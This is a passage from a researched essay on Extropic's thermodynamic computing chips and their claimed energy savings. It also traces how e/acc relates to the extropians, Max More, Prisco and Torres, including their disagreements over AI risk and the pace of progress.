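| Time a pbit takes to forget its state (about 100 nanoseconds) | Measured on a chip |
| Energy used by the random-bit circuit | Simulations with the chip manufacturer's transistor models |
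| Energy for combining the neighbours' signals | Physical model of a possible circuit |
| Energy for timing and communication | Physical reasoning |
| Quality of the pictures | Simulation of the machine on GPUs |
| Energy used by the GPU | Operations counted, divided by the manufacturer's rated efficiency |

Each model in the chain has a grid of 70 by 70 pbits, or 4,900, and the machine updates the whole grid 250 times per step. At an estimated 2 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per update, eight steps use about 20 billionths of a joule per picture. If each update took 20 femtojoules instead, the advantage would shrink to a thousandfold. The method for the GPU also underestimates its consumption, which favours the GPU in the comparison. The energy estimate could therefore be well off without undermining the case for the machine on this task.

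The bigger doubt is whether the advantage holds on harder tasks. Jelinčič and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Their design couldn't handle these alone, so they added a conventional neural network to translate the photographs into bits and back. The combination matched a purely conventional image generator whose network was about ten times larger, and they put the total energy saving at roughly tenfold. Once conventional computing uses most of the energy, making the other part use 10,000 times less makes little difference to the total. They called this a naive first attempt and expect to improve on it.

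Extropic also paid an independent researcher to replicate the work and published the code, so anyone with a GPU can check the simulations. But these checks can't settle how much energy a real machine would use. After the paper appeared in *npj Unconventional Computing*, The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* noted that only the random-number circuit had been built.

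### The hardware up to December 2026

That circuit is on X0, a test chip that Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware* dates to early 2025. In October 2025 the company revealed XTR-0, a desktop system that connects X0 chips to a conventional processor, and released THRML, a free software library for simulating its future machines. It admitted that X0 was too small to be commercially useful.

By summer 2026 the company had built dozens of XTR-0 systems and sent them to early users, according to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026). It had also released Torx, a framework for writing programs made of random steps. In an experiment with Torx, X0's pbits supplied the random numbers for two standard estimation methods, and the results matched those from ordinary software. The experiment ran on real hardware, but it shows only that the pbits are a usable source of randomness.

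The larger chip, Z1, has 269,568 pbits, each connected to sixteen others. Extropic has finished the design and sent it for manufacture, and it plans early access in 2027. The chip has room for several copies of the simulated clothing model, which had about 50,000 pbits in total, so it could allow the first proper test of the 10,000-fold estimate. In its published specifications, Extropic puts Z1's power below one watt and its sampling rate above 50 million a second. If every pbit updates that often, each update uses less than 74 femtojoules. That is compatible with the paper's figure of 2 femtojoules but also with a figure thirty times higher, so the specifications don't settle whether the estimate is right.

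Extropic plans a server card with sixteen Z1 chips and, for 2027, a cluster with a billion pbits, or about 3,700 chips. On 29 July 2026, Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent from the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. The money would help bring the first clusters online, test the chips on generative AI and produce a successor, Z1.5, at an American factory. The letter was apparently one of seven that the department signed that day, worth $874 million in total according to NIST, the US standards agency.

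In September the company turned to transformers, the type of model behind chatbots. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) again relies on energy estimates, and reports a saving of more than a hundredfold over Nvidia's H100 GPU for a transformer-like model. Z1 would share the work with a conventional chip. Transformers need definite numbers rather than random samples, so the machine would have to average the output of its pbits, using some of its capacity to remove the noise it was designed to use.

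### Noise, order and ancestry

Despite Extropic's name, its computer would increase total entropy when it turned random bits into a picture of a shoe. A Fashion-MNIST picture has 784 pixels. If each is black or white at random, their entropy is 784 times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 543 in units of Boltzmann's constant, so producing one definite picture removes at most 543 units. The machine would also give off 20 billionths of a joule as heat, which would add about 5 trillion units to the room. A GPU would add far more, but both machines, like a refrigerator, create a little order while adding much more entropy elsewhere.

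In 2023 Verdon's company, Extropic, described a computer that, "instead of suppressing the natural entropy of the world, achieves symbiosis with it". This is closer to e/acc's welcoming attitude to entropy than to the extropians' hostility, although the entropy here is just electrical noise. The company is closer to the extropians on waste, since its pitch is that its chips would produce less heat for the same work. That fits the enthusiasm for entropy in the *Notes* only if more efficient computing leads people to do so much more of it that total energy use rises. Extropic does want far more AI, and its stated mission is to remove the energy limits on it.

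Extropic's engineering has its own origins. The company's *TSU 101* (2025) acknowledges that similar designs had existed in universities for decades, and claims only that Extropic's is the first that standard chip factories can produce at scale. The design also doesn't rely on dissipative adaptation, the hypothesis about driven matter behind e/acc's view of life.

Others are building such machines without using extropian vocabulary. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) presents CN101, a chip from the company Normal Computing. Camsari's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) reports a working machine with nearly four times as many pbits as a Z1 chip, made by networking reprogrammable digital chips.

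Apart from its name, Extropic's outlook is the only remaining evidence that the company descends from the extropians. In 2025 it wrote that abundant AI would help cure disease and augment human cognition, and called AI a fundamental driver of civilisation's progress. More's principles include the same hopes for intelligence and health. But most AI companies now talk this way, so the outlook is weaker evidence than the name.

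## How extropians and critics have judged the kinship, 2023 to 2026

Giulio Prisco, a physicist turned writer who joined the Extropians list in the late 1990s, still calls himself an extropian. In December 2023, soon after *Forbes* revealed who Beff Jezos was, he wrote in his newsletter, Turing Church, that e/acc gave him "similar vibes". He had looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none. He thought the movement was mostly about AI for the moment, but really about everything the list used to discuss, including nanotechnology, mind uploading, cryptocurrency and expansion into space.

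Prisco was on the list, so his word counts for something, though some of e/acc's chief opponents were on it too.

In *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, Prisco (2024) called e/acc a version of extropianism "adapted to this decade". He traced both back to the Italian futurists, who glorified speed and machines in the early twentieth century, so in his account Max More is one of several ancestors of e/acc. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen quotes the futurists' founder in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", probably the best-known e/acc text. Prisco had reservations about Nick Land's picture of history, which he found indifferent to human suffering, and asked for an e/acc "with a human face".

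### The TESCREAL family

The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of all these movements, also saw them as related. In *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, published in Truthdig in December 2023, Torres places e/acc within TESCREAL, an acronym that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that decisions now should give heavy weight to the vast number of people who may live in the far future.

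Torres bases the kinship mainly on shared goals. Verdon and the longtermists both want civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use all the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. The longtermist Toby Ord puts humanity's current use at 12 trillion watts, about a ten-thousandth of what is available on the planet. Verdon wants to maximise energy use itself, while longtermists want to maximise value, but they would need the same energy to fill a galaxy with happy digital minds. Torres places the two movements an inch apart on an imagined map of ideologies five feet across, and calls their quarrel over AI a family dispute.

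Some of e/acc's opponents agree with it about most technologies. Rob Bensinger, who works at the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, answered "doomer" when someone on Twitter asked whether there was a name for people who are e/acc about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance.

Torres has less evidence for extropianism in particular: the libertarian politics, the name of Verdon's company, Prisco's newsletter and a line from Andreessen's manifesto. Andreessen writes that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". Torres reads this as an echo of More's proactionary principle. But that principle weighs a technology's risks as well as what is lost by restricting it, and Andreessen considers only what is lost. Torres also quotes Prisco, so the two verdicts of December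 2023 aren't independent.

Defenders of the movements object that the acronym TESCREAL hides what their members think. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* describes a habit of hearing one defender of a philosophy express one opinion and deducing the rest. It adds that abstract longtermist arguments don't guide the daily decisions of most people who build technology in Silicon Valley. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* suggests Torres's real quarrel may be with analytic moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments.

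The objection that Torres's map hides disagreement is strongest on policy. Mindplex reported that when veterans of the Extropians list debated AI online in January 2026, Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Verdon, by contrast, wants AI in as many hands as possible. The map is fairly accurate about views of the far future but a poor guide to what people will do about AI now, because those who agree about the far future can still want opposite laws.

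### More's verdict

Max More published his essay "Effective Accelerationism" on 29 October 2024 in *The Biostasis Standard*, a group newsletter about preserving people at death for later revival. He opens by asking readers how fast they want technological progress to be, and says there is probably a neat acronym for whatever they answer.

In his summary of the essay, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, More writes that e/acc has "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and in several Singularitarian writers. He mentions that the economist Noah Smith had noticed e/acc's "extropian enthusiasm". He finds errors in how e/acc contrasts itself with transhumanism and criticises its call to follow the will of the universe, but he concludes that e/acc is "more right than wrong".

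"Unacknowledged" is correct, since the founding *Notes* never mention the extropians. To support the bigger claim of "roots", More would need evidence that Verdon or bayeslord had read the extropians or learned from people who had. Smith's remark does not provide that, because it is only about enthusiasm. More also has a stake in the answer because he founded the extropian philosophy.

### The will of the universe

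In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord explain the "will of the universe" as a "thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations". England's physics doesn't establish such a bias. Even if it did, it would only describe what tends to happen. Concluding what people ought to do requires the further premise that people ought to promote whatever the universe tends towards, and Jezos and bayeslord give no argument for it. Torres calls the step from what tends to happen to what people ought to do a fallacy that any undergraduate philosophy student would recognise.

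A reader commenting on the *Notes* made the same objection with a story about a doctor. He could treat your mother's cancer, but instead he tells you that the universe wills her death so that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. He is right about the chemistry, but his advice is monstrous. The founders of e/acc could answer that the universe also produced oncologists, but then they would be choosing among the universe's tendencies and would need some other standard to choose by.

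More had objected to a similar way of reasoning long before e/acc existed. In his 2009 conference abstract *Hyperagency and Hope*, he accused the critics of transhumanism of "idolizing" the natural limits of human biology, and said that the point of transhumanism was to overcome limits that nobody had chosen. He had also reasoned this way himself, as his 1996 remarks on evolution show.

Prisco accepts the idea that the universe has a will but tries to soften it. He reasons that people are part of the universe, so their will is part of its will, and it can't be completely indifferent to their hopes. But a regulator who wants to stop AI is also part of the universe, so if everybody's wishes count, the will of the universe no longer favours acceleration.

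Verdon has a better reply. In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 podcast episode, he told the physicist Steve Hsu that civilisation has to advance technologically to persist. If he is right, anyone who wants civilisation to last has a reason to want growth, and that argument contains no fallacy. But the wish for civilisation to last doesn't come from physics, and Yudkowsky shares it while disputing Verdon's factual claim.

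Verdon also told Hsu that progress is inevitable and that nobody can stop it, which makes it hard to see why it needs a movement. He answered that people can at least avoid causing "unnecessary suffering on the way there". This answer assumes that suffering matters, but in the same interview he had dismissed it as a measure of anything because physics gives it no objective definition.

### Human successors

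Jezos and bayeslord contrast e/acc with transhumanism. They argue that treating transhumanism as the only moral path is like the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe, and that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe shouldn't stay "perpetually anchored to the human form".

This description of the extropians is wrong. Contributors to More's journal *Extropy* treated uploading as a feasible goal, and estimated that a faithful simulation of a brain would take about 10^18 bits of memory and 10^16 operations a second. An uploaded person would have no biological body. Torres, who has little sympathy for More's philosophy, agrees with him on this point and writes that most transhumanists have no allegiance to biology. Torres also quotes Bostrom, who thinks that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe.

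There is still a real difference underneath the error. The point of uploading is that the person in the computer is still you. Verdon is also content with successors who were never anybody. He described the possibilities to Hsu as a trade-off between adapting to a changing environment and staying recognisably human:

- People stay biological and unchanged, become less and less fit for their environment and die out.
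- They change their genes quickly, perhaps with AI to guide them.
- They merge with machines, through wearable devices or implants.
- Wholly synthetic minds, with no tie to human beings, go their own way.

Verdon expects life to try all of these and says he is at peace with that. More, by contrast, places his hopes in people who change and survive the change. But Moravec had also welcomed machine successors, so the disagreement is clearer between Verdon and More than between e/acc and the extropians as a group.

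Prisco agrees with the scientist James Lovelock that digital life will take over from humans, and he finds this "a beautiful destiny". He would also like people to be part of it, and he believes that these "mind children" will take people with them because they will contain parts copied from human minds. He imagines a brain implant that records enough data to build a statistical model of someone's inner language. Proposals for uploading have always raised the question of whether a copy like this would be the person or only a good imitation.

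### Individual lives and the growth of civilisation

Verdon told Hsu that free energy capture is a much better measure of a civilisation's progress than happiness. By that measure, a civilisation where people die at 80 and are replaced is equal to one where the same people live for 800 years, provided both have the same population and energy use. The shorter-lived civilisation might even do better in the long run, since turnover helps a population adapt. For More, the difference between the two is much of the reason to want technology at all.

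More ends his summary with an alternative he calls "long/acc", or longevity accelerationism, which starts from the importance of life extension. In the January 2026 debate, he made the related argument that everyone now alive is on course to die of ageing, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area, could help prevent this. He concluded that the risk of *not* using AGI should also be considered.

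Concern for individuals can justify more haste than concern for civilisation does. Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, and AGI would either give her another 400 by curing ageing or kill everyone. If she counts only her own years, she comes out slightly ahead on average even with a 90% chance of disaster, because a tenth of 440 is 44. Anyone who also counts future generations would find the same bet appalling. More has not endorsed any such number, and he has a reason to be less hurried. In Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*, he recommends biostasis, his preferred word for cryonics, as a "Plan A" because the biological breakthroughs may come too late for his generation. If people can be preserved until those breakthroughs arrive, they lose less from delay.

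Verdon also wants longer lives. He told Hsu that AI might help people change their genes to become more intelligent and live longer, and that nobody could put a price on that. He thinks markets turn self-interest into what he calls "emergent altruism", so that what is good for civilisation is usually good for the people in it. That leaves exceptions, and Jezos and bayeslord don't discuss what a civilisation owes to people who no longer contribute to its growth.

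The extropians disagree on this point. Prisco wants e/acc to keep a human face only "as far as possible" because he puts humanity's cosmic duty first, a position closer to Verdon's than to More's.

### Risk and speed

In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". Max More had defined his optimism in contrast to faith. Under his proactionary principle, people weigh the risks and benefits of new technology themselves, while Jezos and bayeslord leave that to the market.

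Verdon defended his position to Hsu with a distinction from computer science between exploitation, which means repeating the best option found so far, and exploration, which means trying others in case one is better. A diner who always orders the same dish avoids bad meals but never finds a better dish. Verdon thinks that people who want to slow AI are too anxious to live with uncertainty, so they would cut off exploration and forgo benefits that nobody can yet estimate. The analogy is fair up to a point, but it leaves out the risk that a bad outcome from AI could be fatal.

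He argued that dwelling on disasters helps to cause them, and gave the example of researchers obsessed with dangerous viruses who explore designs close to the worst ones, and then something leaks from the laboratory. The example supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because the leak results from exploration, and a rule against the research would have prevented it.

Verdon's own fear is a large gap in AI capability between one company or country and the rest, since the stronger party could predict and dominate the weaker. His remedy is to spread AI widely, with open-source models as an imperfect means. Torres likens this to the American gun lobby's argument that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. The comparison is unkind, but Verdon's remedy does depend on defence being about as easy as attack. A thousand laboratories with equally good AI might still take months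 to make a vaccine while one engineered virus spread.

Yudkowsky's opponents in the January debate favoured the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect safeguards cover each other's holes, and spoke of building defences such as vaccines in advance. They still argued for going ahead with AI, but put more weight on deliberate protection than Verdon does.

### Where they stand now

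Max More has grown more doubtful about how fast change will come. He published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June 2025 and "The Non-Singular Singularity" that August. He expects economic habits, organisations and human psychology to slow change, so that AI brings a surge of progress without a sudden break. In the August essay he asked whether people could keep change accelerating while avoiding an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky once hoped for. The founders of e/acc, by contrast, want to bring their technocapital singularity closer.

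A reader of More's August essay pointed out that American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% over the next 35 years. Someone who appears to be More replied, agreeing that recent decades do little to support the idea of smooth exponential growth, but said AI might change this.

More and Prisco have moved in opposite directions. Prisco used to find the extropians' timelines unrealistic, but AI has made him far more hopeful about all their technologies. More told Prisco that he doubts current language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing soon. He also said that technology adoption often follows an S-curve, starting slowly because of regulation and culture.

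Meanwhile, people inside the AI companies have begun asking for a slower pace. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,386 employees of these companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for the companies to slow the improvement of their models, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. Such rapid progress is hard to reconcile with More's doubts about what current AI can do, but it is compatible with his S-curve, because a model can improve quickly while businesses and hospitals take years to use it.

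Verdon had already argued against stopping in July, before Amodei's essay, when he asked Hsu, "Why stop now? Why be Luddites?" He said that panicking and shutting everything down was the way to get a bad future, and he found it suspicious that warnings of doom overlapped with AI companies' attempts to win favourable regulation. He accused Anthropic in particular of being obsessed with building a "singleton", a single dominant AI.

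Ben Goertzel, whom Prisco counts as a fellow cosmist, objected just as quickly to Amodei's proposal, calling it dubious within days in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026). He considers Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction "extremely incorrect". Prisco, too, places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp". He has been moving away from the label "transhumanist" and now prefers "Extropian".
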